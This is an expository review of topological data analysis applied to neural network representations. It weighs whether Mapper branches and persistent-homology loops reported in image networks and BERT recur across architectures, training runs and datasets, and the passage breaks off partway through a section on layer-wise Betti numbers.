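# Do the topological structures found in neural network representations generalise across architectures and datasets?

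## How topological methods describe activations, and what it means for a finding to generalise

Topological data analysis describes the shape of data using properties that survive stretching and bending, such as how many pieces a shape has and how many holes run through it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of many simple units, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, for every input. A layer may have hundreds or thousands of units, so its activations have too many dimensions to plot directly. Topological methods summarise them as a few counts, a diagram or a graph.

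Researchers using these and related methods have reported branches that separate classes of image, loops that pass through the parts of an animal's body, and circles formed by a language model's representations of the days of the week. Many of these reports rest on one network or a handful. If the same shapes appear in other networks, understanding one network tells researchers something about the others; otherwise, they have to study each network separately. Whether the shapes generalise depends partly on what the methods measure and partly on what counts as "the same shape".

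### From a layer to a point cloud

When a trained network processes an input, each unit in a layer produces a number. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector for that input. Each vector gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so the vectors for many inputs form a point cloud.

The analyst has to choose the inputs and the layer, and usually a position as well. A convolutional image network applies the same units at every position in a grid over the image, so a single image yields many activation vectors per layer. In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its middle layers produces a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 vectors per image. The researchers kept one vector per image, chosen at random away from the edges of the grid, giving 300,000 points from 300,000 images. In three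 of the network's earlier layers, the points lie in 256, 480 and 512 dimensions.

A random position may land on the horse or on the grass behind it, so Purvine, Brown and colleagues tried other rules in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*: keep every position, keep the one with the longest vector, or keep one that mostly covers the foreground or the background. Each rule gives a different cloud from the same layer of the same network. Some other methods for comparing layers join the whole grid into one long vector, so each image becomes a single point in a much larger space. In a language model, the position is a token (a word or a piece of one), and the analyst must choose whether to read the activations at the word that names a concept, at the end of the sentence, or somewhere else. Because of these choices, two groups that both describe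 "the shape of layer 12" may be describing different objects.

### Betti numbers

The simplest topological description of a shape is a short list of counts called Betti numbers. β0 counts connected pieces, β1 counts loops and β2 counts enclosed voids. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) gives the Betti numbers of the three shapes that matter most for work on neural networks. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0) because it is one piece with no loops or voids. A circle has (1, 1, 0). A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has (1, 2, 1) because one loop runs around the tube, another runs around the central hole, and the surface encloses the hollow inside the tube.

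*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) gives a formal definition of when a loop counts as a hole in a shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. A cycle is a combination of edges with no loose ends. Some cycles are the boundary of a filled region and so enclose no hole. β1 is the number of independent cycles that remain once all such boundaries count as zero, and the other Betti numbers are defined the same way in lower and higher dimensions.

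Many different shapes have the same Betti numbers. A disc, a straight line and a single point all have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), and so does a tree with fifty branches, since it can shrink to a point without tearing. Branches that separate one class from another are among the best-known structures reported in activations, but Betti numbers do not show them. This is one reason the field uses both persistent homology, for pieces, loops and voids, and Mapper, for branching.

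### Persistent homology

A point cloud has no interesting topology by itself, because it has one piece for every point and no holes (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023, *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*). Loops appear only when the gaps between neighbouring points are filled, which requires choosing how close two points must be to count as neighbours. Persistent homology tries every such distance in turn.

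The usual construction is the Vietoris-Rips complex, which has an edge between every two points that lie at most a distance r apart. Wherever edges join three points to each other, the complex includes the filled triangle; wherever they join four, it includes the filled tetrahedron, and so on into higher dimensions. As *Persistent Homology and Applied Homotopy Theory* (2020) describes, the complex is a set of separate points when r is below the smallest distance between points, and one solid piece when r is above the largest. As r grows between these extremes, pieces merge, and loops and voids open and then fill. The value of r at which a feature appears is its birth, the value at which it disappears is its death, and the difference is its persistence. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other.

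Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 show how this works. Neighbours lie 2·sin(π/7) ≈ 0.868 apart. Below that distance, the points form seven separate pieces. At 0.868, seven edges join them into a ring, so β0 drops from seven to one and β1 rises from zero to one. At 1.564, each point also connects to the points two steps away, and thin triangles fill in along the rim but leave the centre open. The hole fills only when a triangle encloses the centre. The sides of such a triangle must span seven steps in total, so at least one side must span three. The loop therefore disappears at 2·sin(3π/7) ≈ 1.950, the distance between points three steps apart.

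With twelve points the loop is born at 0.518. A triangle around the centre now needs three sides of four steps each, so the loop dies at 1.732. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) gives the general rule that when n evenly spaced points each connect to the k nearest on either side, the complex has the shape of a circle exactly when k/n is strictly between zero and one third.

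| Evenly spaced points on a unit circle | Loop appears | Loop disappears | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | never | – | – |
| 4 | 1.414 | 2.000 | 0.586 |
| 7 | 0.868 | 1.950 | 1.082 |
| 12 | 0.518 | 1.732 | 1.214 |

A loop in a persistence diagram needs at least four points, because a triangle is filled in as soon as its last edge appears. The corners of a square are enough to produce one, so a loop does not prove that a network contains a continuous circle. This matters particularly for language models, because there are only seven weekdays and twelve months to represent.

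Small samples can also miss a circle that exists. Park (2026), in *Homotopy distributions for Vietoris-Rips complexes of random circle samples*, calculated the exact probabilities for points placed at random on a circle. At a scale just below a third of the circumference, measured along the arc, a loop forms only if every gap between neighbouring points is smaller than the scale. The chance of this is 1 − 7(2/3)⁶ + 21(1/3)⁶, or about 41 per cent, for seven points and about 86 per cent for twelve.

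The construction sometimes adds features that the underlying shape lacks. By Adamaszek and Adams's theorem, the complex built on the twelve evenly spaced points has three voids between distances 1.732 and 1.932, although the points all lie on a flat circle. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) proves that even an arbitrarily dense sample from a polygon's outline can yield such spurious features, and that changing the distance measure can remove or create them. Analysts usually discard short-lived features as noise and trust long-lived ones. Theory supports this habit for smooth closed shapes, where the complex has the right topology if the sample is dense enough and r is small enough. With activations, though, nobody knows in advance whether the points come from a smooth shape or whether the sample is dense enough.

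Noise in high dimensions can also hide a real loop. Damrich and colleagues took a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The noise adds up across coordinates, so two points at the same place on the circle end up about 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 apart, which is more than the circle's diameter of 2. Two points on opposite sides end up about 3.2 apart. All distances become similar, and the true loop becomes hard to distinguish from accidental ones. They recovered it by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring distance through random walks on the resulting network. Activation clouds often have several hundred dimensions, so failing to find a loop with ordinary distances is weak evidence that none exists.

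One way to compare two networks is to compare their diagrams. The standard distances, which Ballester and colleagues define, pair the features in one diagram with those in the other and let a feature without a partner move to the diagonal, where birth equals death. The bottleneck distance is the longest move in the best pairing, and the Wasserstein distances add the moves up. The bottleneck distance between the loops of the seven-point and twelve-point circles is 0.350, although both samples come from the same circle. Doubling every activation would double every birth and death without changing the shape. A distance between two diagrams may therefore reflect sample size or scale, and a small distance does not guarantee that the two networks place the same inputs in corresponding positions.

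### Mapper

*Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson, 2007) introduced Mapper, which turns a point cloud into a graph. The analyst chooses a lens, a function that assigns one number to each point. The algorithm divides the range of that function into overlapping intervals, collects the points whose values fall into each interval, and runs an ordinary clustering method on each collection separately. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their clusters share a point, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

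Rathore and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a noisy circle. Their lens is the distance from the lowest point, and they divide its range into three intervals with a 30 per cent overlap. The points in the nearest interval form one cluster at the bottom of the circle, and those in the farthest form one at the top. The middle interval contains the left and right flanks, which are too far apart to cluster together and so form two clusters. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes when their clusters share points. The top and bottom clusters each share points with both flanks, so the graph is a closed ring of four nodes and four edges, which summarises the circle's shape reasonably well.

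Small changes to the settings can remove the loop. With only two overlapping intervals, the same circle gives a graph with a bottom node and a top node joined by a single edge, which has no loop. If the intervals don't overlap, the graph has no edges. The choice of lens matters as much. Work on activations commonly uses the length of the vector, which is its distance from the origin, as the lens. If a network placed its points on a perfect circle around the origin, they would all have the same length, and Mapper with this lens would return a single node.

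Graphs of real activations depend on several settings. Rathore and colleagues used 70 intervals and overlaps of 20, 30 and 50 per cent. Their clustering method, DBSCAN, groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as outliers. It requires a radius within which two points count as close, which they either fixed at 1,000 for all layers or fitted to each layer, giving values from 260 to 1,750. With three overlaps and two rules for the radius, each layer of the same network has six graphs.

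Singh and colleagues already recognised that one can check a Mapper graph by varying the coarseness and trusting the features that remain. *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019) develops this idea into a score that helps an analyst find ranges of settings where the output is stable. Even then, comparing the graphs of two networks is largely done by eye, as Purvine and colleagues say of most of their own Mapper experiments. A Mapper graph is therefore useful for suggesting where to look, but it is weaker evidence that two networks agree than a numerical comparison would be.

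### What can change between studies

Anyone who claims that a structure "generalises" needs to specify what changed. The smallest change is a new seed, the random starting point of training, which gives another network with the same design and training data. A larger change is a new architecture, meaning a different network design. The dataset can change in two ways that are easy to confuse. New training data produce a new network, whereas new inputs for the analysis produce only a new point cloud from the same network. The analysis settings can also change, including the position in the grid, the measure of distance, the lens and the overlap.

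A finding that generalises in one of these ways is only weak evidence that it generalises in the others. A loop that recurs over a hundred seeds may still depend on the architecture those networks share. If the analyst never varied the lens, a branch that appears in four architectures may depend on that choice. Purvine and colleagues, for instance, used persistent homology to compare 100 networks that differed only in their seed, then used Mapper to study other architectures and a second set of images. Their evidence about seeds and their evidence about architectures therefore concern different measurements.

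The universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits, where a circuit is a group of units and connections that together perform an identifiable step. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues credit it to Li and colleagues (2015) and Olah and colleagues (2020). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that if the hypothesis were false, understanding large language models would be close to hopeless, since each network could solve the same task in its own way. That is too stark, because the hypothesis comes in degrees. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge, and a weak form, in which networks arrive at the same algorithms but encode them differently, so a detailed finding about one model may not carry over to another. *When the Coffee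 Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) instead uses "strong" for basic elements that every model must reach, and "weak" for similar features given a particular task, dataset and architecture. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes more exactly that two seeds learn the same features up to a rotation of the activation space. Topology would suit that version well, since a rotation preserves every distance between points and hence every persistence diagram computed from ordinary distances. *What, Where, and How* (2026) objects that most of this literature treats universality as one yes-or-no question, and splits it into parts that get different answers.

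### Same summary, same meaning, same role

Topological findings need a split of their own, according to how much recurs.

The weakest claim of generalisation is that two networks have matching topological summaries, such as equal Betti numbers, nearby persistence diagrams, or Mapper graphs that both branch. A match tells us less when the summary arises easily. Many shapes have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), so two point clouds that share them may have almost nothing else in common. A match on (1, 2, 1) is less likely to be a coincidence, but it still doesn't show whether the two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way.

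A stronger claim is that the structure recurs with the same meaning attached to its parts. Suppose two language models each place the seven days of the week evenly on a circle. The days can be arranged in 360 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same order. All 360 give the same persistence diagram, but only one is the order of the week. To show that the meaning recurs, an analyst has to check the labels, for example that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday in both models, or that the branch that holds horses in one network has a counterpart that holds horses in the other.

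The strongest claim is that the structure plays the same role in the computation. Observing activations cannot establish this, whichever tool one uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply a distinction from the study of causation to interpretability. Observing that activations occur together with a behaviour supports a claim of association, but a claim about what the activations do requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes them and watches the output. In their example, the activations in a layer predict whether a model refuses a request, but some other concept, encoded earlier, may be driving both. If replacing the activations changes the refusals, that rules out this explanation for the conditions tested, but it does not show that this layer is *the* mechanism of refusal.

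Finding a circle of weekdays in a model's activations also doesn't show that the model calculates with it. The circle might be a by-product of which words appear near each other in the training text, and the rest of the network might never use a weekday's position on it. A direct test is to move the activation from Monday's position to Tuesday's during a run and check whether the answer to "what day comes two days later?" changes from Wednesday to Thursday. If it does, the circle has a role in that model. A second model needs its own test, because two networks can have the same circle with the same labels while only one of them uses it.

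## Mapper graphs of image and text networks

Some of the earliest Mapper studies of neural networks examined weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and later studies examined activations. In a convolutional network, many of the weights are arranged in small grids called filters. The network slides each filter across the image, and the filter responds most strongly where the image resembles it. *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson, 2018) treats each 3 by 3 filter as a point with nine coordinates and examines the shape that the points from many networks form together.

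### A circle of edge filters

They began with 6,400 first-layer filters from 100 small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They normalised the filters, kept the 1,920 (30 per cent) in the densest regions, and ran Mapper on those. Their lenses were the first two principal components, the directions along which the points vary most. The graph was a ring. Each filter on it responds to an edge between light and dark, and the angle of the edge changes steadily around the ring. Persistent homology, which needs no lens, also found one long-lived loop in these points. Ballester and colleagues note that Carlsson and co-workers described a similar structure in small patches of natural photographs in 2008, so the ring may reflect images in general more than any particular network.

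This ring can recur in different networks with the same meaning. The nine weights refer to the same nine positions in every network, so a researcher can check that the filter for vertical edges lies between filters for edges tilted slightly to either side. Activation vectors can't be compared this directly, because the 200th unit of one network need not correspond to the 200th unit of another.

The ring did not appear everywhere. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also examined networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and two larger networks, VGG16 and VGG19, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

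| Networks | Layer | Circle of edge filters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small networks, MNIST | first | clear |
| The same networks | second | very weak |
| 100 small networks, CIFAR-10 in greyscale | first | not found; five clusters instead |
| The same networks | second | present |
| 60 small networks, CIFAR-10 in colour | first | present, with two weaker circles |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 2 to 12 | dominant |
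| VGG16, ImageNet | 13 | another circle dominates |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5 | the circle from VGG16's layer 13 dominates |

VGG16 and VGG19 have closely related designs and the same training data, yet the same circle dominates at different depths. Comparing them only at layer 5 would wrongly suggest that they have different structures. The design of the small networks also affected which circle was strongest. In 82 networks with a single convolutional layer and no max-pooling (a step that keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood), an unfamiliar circle was stronger than the circle of edges. The result also depends on when in training a network is examined. In the greyscale networks, the ring appeared in the first layer after 400 training steps and had broken apart by step 500.

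Most of these point clouds pool the filters of many networks. A ring in a pooled cloud does not prove that each network has one, because each might contribute only an arc. But pooling cannot explain every case, since the ring also appears in the second layer of a single greyscale network, and VGG16 is a single network too.

Some shapes in weights follow almost entirely from the experiment's set-up. Ballester and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Gabella plotted how the weights leading into each unit changed as a network learned MNIST. The Mapper graph of the output layer had ten branches, which matches the number of digits but also the number of units in that layer. In Gabella's first experiment all the weights started at zero, so the ten units' weights followed paths from the same point. These paths went in different directions and formed ten branches, so any network with ten outputs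 would probably give the same number.

### Branches and loops in InceptionV1

Rathore and colleagues applied Mapper to network activations in TopoAct, an interactive tool described in a 2021 journal article. They used 300,000 images, 300 from each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, and mapped the last layer of each of InceptionV1's nine modules (3a to 5b). Six combinations of settings per layer gave 54 graphs, all using the length of the activation vector as the lens.

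Users of the tool can interpret a node by looking at its three most common classes, with sample photographs, or at a synthetic picture. To make the picture, the software starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the network's activation points in nearly the same direction as the node's average vector. The researchers acknowledge that these pictures are often hard to read. Names such as "leg" and "face" are their interpretations of the pictures and photographs.

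Their best-known example comes from layer 4c, in the middle of the network. The most common classes in one node of 381 vectors are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig", which look unrelated. Two branches leave this node. The classes along one are mostly breeds of dog and horse, and the synthetic pictures resemble animal legs. The images along the other contain people, often in close-up, and the synthetic pictures resemble distorted faces. This makes sense of the mixed node, because photographs of rugby players and elephants include both legs and faces. The split therefore separates visual features that many classes share.

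At layer 5a, a node of 398 vectors containing both birds and dogs, including oystercatchers and Brittany spaniels, splits into two branches. One contains robins, bee-eaters and lorikeets, with pictures of an eye and a beak in profile. The other contains dogs, wolves and foxes, with pictures of eyes and snouts. A third split, again at layer 4c, divides a node of 136 vectors from vehicle images into round, dark wheels and the texture of tyre treads.

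The loops are smaller and harder to interpret. One at layer 4d has six nodes, all dominated by dogs and foxes. Around the loop, the pictures seem to show fur on the body, then fur around the nose, then ears, and finally eyes and noses. One node is unclear and also includes Siamese cats and hogs. Another six-node loop, at layer 5a, has bird faces on one side and bodies, legs and feathers on the other. One of its nodes mixes partridges and ruffed grouse with leopards and jaguars, apparently because their textures are similar.

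| Structure | Layer | Overlap | Clustering radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg–face branches | 4c | 30% | 1,330, fitted to the layer |
| Wheel–tread branches | 4c | 30% | 1,330, fitted to the layer |
| Fur–nose–ear–eye loop | 4d | 30% | 1,000, fixed |
| Bird–mammal branches | 5a | 30% | 1,000, fixed |
| Bird loop | 5a | 30% | 790, fitted to the layer |

At layer 5a, Rathore and colleagues show the bird–mammal split in a graph built with a radius of 1,000 and the bird loop in one built with a radius of 790, so they do not establish that both structures exist under the same settings.

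A loop in these graphs also differs from a circle of weekdays. The lens is vector length, and with a 30 per cent overlap only neighbouring intervals share points, so each edge joins a cluster of vectors to a cluster of slightly longer ones. A loop forms when a cluster splits in two as length increases and the two parts later rejoin. A loop of six nodes can span at most four of the 70 intervals, since it has to go up and come back down in six steps. The order "fur, nose, ear, eye" therefore describes two routes between shorter and longer vectors, and does not show that the network represents body parts as positions on a circle.

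To test whether the branches were real, the team projected points onto their first two principal components. When they projected only the points from the leg–face branches, the two branches lay along different directions, as did the wheel–tread branches when projected the same way. A projection of all 300,000 points from layer 4c showed no such structure, and points from the leg–face split were also scattered in t-SNE and UMAP plots, two common ways of drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The team then projected about 86,000 points from the region around the leg–face split. Points from the split formed clusters separable from neighbouring points, so the team concluded that the split was not spurious.

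That conclusion is reasonable but limited. Mapper had already sorted the points into separate clusters by distance, so some separation is expected in a second distance-based plot. A stricter test would be to draw 300,000 new images and see whether the split reappears, or to apply the same procedure to random data and count how often a comparable split appears. The published projections also cover only branches, so the loops lack even this support.

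### ResNet-18 and BERT

Rathore and colleagues then looked for similar structures in ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers and shortcut connections between them. They trained it on CIFAR-10 to 93.24 per cent accuracy. In the last layer they examined, a node that mixes horses and deer splits into a branch for each animal. None of the earlier layers separated the two so clearly. A second node, containing frogs and cats, splits the same way, and the researchers suggest that frogs and cats had shared a node because they sit in similar postures.

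These two examples come from the same layer but different graphs. The horse–deer graph uses 40 intervals with a 20 per cent overlap, and the frog–cat graph uses 100 intervals with a 40 per cent overlap.

Their third network was BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each token in a sentence. They ran it on 4,780 sentences containing 81,857 tokens and interpreted the graphs with Vivek Srikumar, a specialist in language processing. In layer 3, a group of adjectives divides into words about size, such as "bigger" and "highest", and words about quality, such as "better" and "best". In layer 9, the word "in" appears on two branches, one for uses about time and one for uses about place. Mentions of water separate into groups about the sea, cooking and the weather.

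In layer 12, "me" and "my" start together and then split into separate branches. The corpus includes the sentence "I was riding on me bike", in a dialect that uses "me" for "my", and this "me" falls in the node for "my". The branching therefore reflects the word's role in that sentence as well as its spelling, though one sentence is weak evidence for a general rule.

The team concludes that its findings are not specific to one dataset or architecture. Branching is the feature that recurs across the three networks, but the branches differ in content: legs and faces in one network, horses and deer in another, and pronouns in the third. Branching is also easy to obtain, because a Mapper graph branches wherever a cluster divides as the lens value changes. The main text describes loops only in InceptionV1. This does not show that ResNet-18 and BERT lack loops, since the researchers selected examples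 to illustrate the tool.

### Class branches in four image networks

Purvine and colleagues examined one type of branching more systematically. They ran 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through a single trained ResNet-18, again used vector length as the lens, and drew each node as a pie chart of its class labels. In layer 16, the last convolutional layer, nodes with many classes and short vectors were at the centre of the graph. Branches with longer vectors led outwards, and each contained mostly one class. The pattern faded in earlier layers.

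Using one randomly chosen position per image produced much the same branches as using every position in the grid. Adding a little random noise to the images (standard deviation 0.1) left the graphs largely unchanged, but larger amounts gradually blurred the classes together.

The researchers also report that class branches appear one layer earlier, at layer 15, when they use positions that cover mainly the foreground of the image. Ballester and colleagues doubt this, calling it "not evident from the experiments". The numerical results offer little support for the claim, because the sampling rule only slightly affected how well the nodes separated the classes. Background positions also produced clear class branches at layers 15 and 16. Purvine and colleagues infer that the background helps the network tell classes apart. Another possible explanation is that a "background" position may still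 respond to part of the animal, because positions deep in the network draw on a wide area of the image.

To measure the separation, they defined three kinds of purity. The purity of a node is one divided by the number of classes in it. The purity of a point is the average purity of the nodes that contain it, and the purity of a class is the average purity of its points. Suppose one node contains only horses, a second contains horses and deer, and a third contains horses, deer, cats and dogs. Their purities are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. A horse image in both the first and second nodes has a purity of 3/4, and one in only the third node has a purity of 1/4. If these were the only two horse images, the class "horse" would have a purity of 1/2.

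Purity rose with depth, matching the visual impression. But the highest class purity was a little under 0.6, so even in the best case many nodes must have contained more than one class.

The measure ignores proportions, so a node with one deer and 99 horses scores the same as a node with 50 of each. Ballester and colleagues describe an alternative, an entropy-based score that Zhou and co-workers used in 2023. Entropy measures how evenly the labels are spread. The score is 1 for a node with a single class and 0 for an even mixture of all classes.

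| Contents of a node, with ten classes in the data | Purity by number of classes | Purity by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 horses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99 horses, 1 deer | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 50 horses, 50 deer | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 images from each of ten classes | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Purity by number of classes also depends on node size. If labels were assigned at random from ten equally common classes, a node of five images would have an average purity of about 0.25, and a node of fifty would have about 0.10. Settings that produce smaller nodes therefore raise purity even when the network has learned nothing. Comparisons between layers or networks need nodes of similar size, or a random baseline for each graph.

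To test generality, Purvine and colleagues used four pretrained networks, ResNet-18, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and AlexNet, which differ considerably in design and range from 6.6 million to 61.1 million parameters. They fed the networks 13,000 images from ten ImageNet classes. In the last layer of all four, they saw branches that separated the classes, with both random and foreground positions.

This is the broadest Mapper evidence across architectures considered here. The researchers used 40 intervals and a 25 per cent overlap for every graph, and chose each network's clustering radius by a standard rule based on distances between near neighbours. They therefore could not easily have produced the agreement by adjusting each graph until it looked right. The comparison also includes ResNet-18 with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the class branches persist when the training data change and the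 architecture stays roughly the same.

However, Purvine and colleagues compared the graphs by eye, and they report purity scores only for the CIFAR-10 network. The comparison includes one trained network per architecture, and they used only persistent homology to compare seeds. They did not check whether the same classes lie next to each other in all four graphs. Their result supports a match in general form, in that these classifiers all have class branches near the output.

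### What class branches add to accuracy

This kind of match might arise simply because all four networks classify images well. ResNet-18 and the two Inception networks all end by averaging the activation vectors over the grid, then computing a score for each class with a single linear layer. If v is the averaged vector, the score for class k is w_k·v + b_k, where w_k is a list of learned weights and b_k is a constant. Averaging and linear scoring can be done in either order, so the vector at each grid position contributes separately to every class score.

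As a vector becomes longer without changing direction, the difference between its horse score and its deer score grows in proportion to its length, apart from the constants. Suppose the constants are equal and the horse score leads by 0.5 for each unit of length. At length 1 the lead is 0.5, which the network converts into odds of about 1.6 to 1. At length 10 the lead is 5, and the odds are about 148 to 1. Long vectors can therefore produce high confidence in a class if they point in a direction that suits it, but short vectors cannot.

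With length as the lens, Mapper will therefore tend to place images classified with low confidence at the centre and those classified with high confidence on branches by class. Purvine and colleagues found this pattern, but its absence from an accurate network with this kind of output layer would be more surprising. AlexNet is a partial exception. Several more layers follow its last convolutional layer and could still separate classes that overlap there, so its class branches are slightly more informative.

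The same explanation fits the noise experiment, because noise that makes images harder to classify should also merge the branches. It also fits the use of training images, which a network has already learned to classify and probably separates better than new ones.

Class branches could still be useful if they identified errors that accuracy alone does not reveal. Ballester and colleagues report that Zhou and co-workers tried this on networks trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Zhou's group picked out nodes in which the network was often wrong and used the misclassified images in those nodes for further training. This marginally improved accuracy in a simple network trained on MNIST but had no effect in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

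The details of the branches might also be informative, because accuracy does not determine whether horses share a node with deer or with ships. If several architectures placed the same classes next to each other, that would be evidence of a shared organisation beyond correct answers, although any reasonable network would probably place similar-looking animals close together.

Branches in the middle of a network are harder to predict from accuracy. InceptionV1 could compute its final scores without separating legs from faces in layer 4c, and that split cuts across class labels. The distinctions in BERT's third and ninth layers do not come from an image classifier's output layer either. These findings are more interesting, but Rathore and colleagues describe each in only one network. The Mapper result with the widest support across architectures is therefore also the easiest to predict from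 accuracy.

### How much the settings decide

Analysts usually see the Mapper graph before they make their final choice of settings. Rathore and colleagues warn that people may adjust the settings until they see what they want to see, and regard this confirmation bias as unavoidable without an automatic method for choosing settings. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson say they presented graphs with principal components as the lens partly because these often gave the "best-looking graphs", although they also say their findings held with other lenses.

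Alvarado, Belton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* that Mapper can in principle produce any chosen graph from a dataset with at least as many points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes combined. Palande and Purvine, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on the activation studies above.

A ring of six nodes illustrates the proof. Each data point is assigned to one of the six edges, in any way that leaves no edge empty. Each node then gets a collection made up of the points on the two edges that meet there. Neighbouring nodes share the points on the edge between them, and no other nodes share any. If the clustering step does not split any collection, Mapper returns the ring. This works for data of any shape, provided there are at least six points. By the same argument, 300,000 activation vectors could produce any graph with up to 300,000 edges and no isolated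 nodes.

Alvarado and colleagues call this first construction "admittedly quite contrived", since the lens has the desired graph built into it. Their second construction uses convex regions of three-dimensional space, and they show that the lens can be continuous. Neither result means that Mapper can produce any graph using vector length, equal intervals and DBSCAN. Rathore and colleagues and Purvine and colleagues fixed the lens in advance, which removes most of the freedom that the proof relies on. The theorem shows that a Mapper graph is evidence about the data only to the extent that researchers chose the settings for reasons other than the graph's appearance.

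In *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017) give an automatic rule for choosing settings, which would address this. They consider the usual search for a stable range of settings unsatisfactory because it offers no statistical guarantee.

They treat Mapper as an estimate of an ideal graph, the Reeb graph. The Reeb graph of a continuous shape groups all the points that have the same lens value and shrinks each connected piece of each group to a single point. If the shape is a ring doughnut standing on its edge and the lens is height, the horizontal slices start as one piece, split into two around the hole, and merge again near the top, so the Reeb graph has one loop.

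Carrière and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, the distance between the Mapper graph and the Reeb graph is at most

r + 2ω(δ),

where r is the length of an interval, δ is the distance within which two points count as neighbours, and ω(δ) is the most the lens can change over that distance. They measure the distance between graphs with the bottleneck distance, applied to diagrams of their branches and loops. If the lens is vector length, ω(δ) is at most δ, because moving a point by some distance cannot change its length by more than that distance.

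The bound helps to judge the six-node loops in InceptionV1. With a 30 per cent overlap, the centres of neighbouring intervals are 0.7r apart. A loop that extends over four intervals has a height of 2.1r, and removing it from the diagram takes a move of half that, or 1.05r. The permitted error is r + 2δ, so the loop falls within it unless δ is less than one fortieth of the interval length. The theory therefore cannot confirm that the loops are real, but this does not prove that they are artefacts, since the bound covers the worst case and the theorem assumes a simpler clustering method than DBSCAN.

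Carrière and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no other method can estimate the Reeb graph at a substantially faster rate than Mapper with suitable settings. Their rule estimates δ by comparing the full sample with a smaller subsample, sets the overlap to a value between a third and a half, and calculates the interval length from δ and the overlap. It also lets them calculate which branches and loops are large enough to be statistically significant.

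The method assumes that the data come from a smooth shape, cover it without very sparse regions, and form a large enough sample. For a lens that changes no faster than distance, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/b), where n is the number of points and b is approximately the dimension of the shape. Halving the error takes about four times as many points on a two-dimensional surface and about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions. Rathore and colleagues decided against the method because they could not verify that activations meet these conditions or that 300,000 vectors are enough.

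Vector lengths are also hard to divide into useful intervals because they tend to become similar in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Rathore and colleagues found bell-shaped distributions of length with long tails in every layer of InceptionV1, so intervals of equal width produced some nodes with thousands of vectors and others with only a handful. The branches and loops they describe consist of relatively small nodes, partly because averages over large ones are hard to interpret. They suggest using narrower intervals where points are dense, but leave this for later work. It would be a useful test of whether the same branches and loops still appear.

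Despite these limitations, Mapper is still useful. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) presents it as an exploratory tool for finding loops and flares that merit further study, and it can reveal patterns that a flat projection hides. Researchers still use it on language. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) applies it to text embeddings, which are vectors that represent pieces of text, to study ambiguity.

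The strongest Mapper findings have support from outside the graph. Alvarado and colleagues point to Mapper's use in breast cancer research, where it helped to identify a group of tumours with distinctive mutations and excellent patient survival. Doctors can check both properties without using Mapper. The circle of edge filters has comparable support from persistent homology and from the filters themselves. Purvine and colleagues use class labels as a similar check, because Mapper does not use them to build the graph. By contrast, researchers described branches as "leg" and "face" after seeing them.

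## Persistent homology measured across layers, training runs and architectures

Persistent homology describes a layer with numbers, so researchers can compute it for dozens of networks and average the results, which is much harder with Mapper graphs. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to track how the shape of a class of inputs changes as it passes through an accurate network. They trained at least 30 networks for each of about 40 combinations of dataset and design. They concluded that networks work by simplifying topology, so that a class with many pieces and holes ends up as a single blob. Later results from other networks and measures partly conflict with this conclusion.

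### Betti numbers from layer to layer

Naitzat and colleagues built three datasets with known Betti numbers. Each has two classes, entangled so that no flat boundary can separate them.

| Dataset | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Discs in a plate | nine discs: (9, 0) | a plate with nine holes: (1, 9) |
| Interlocked rings | nine solid rings: (9, 9, 0) | nine solid rings: (9, 9, 0) |
| Nested spheres | nine middle spheres: (9, 0, 9) | nine outer spheres and nine inner balls: (18, 0, 9) |

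The networks were small and fully connected, meaning every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Most had five to ten layers of 15 to 50 units. The analysis included only networks that classified every training example correctly and misclassified about 0.01 per cent of new ones.

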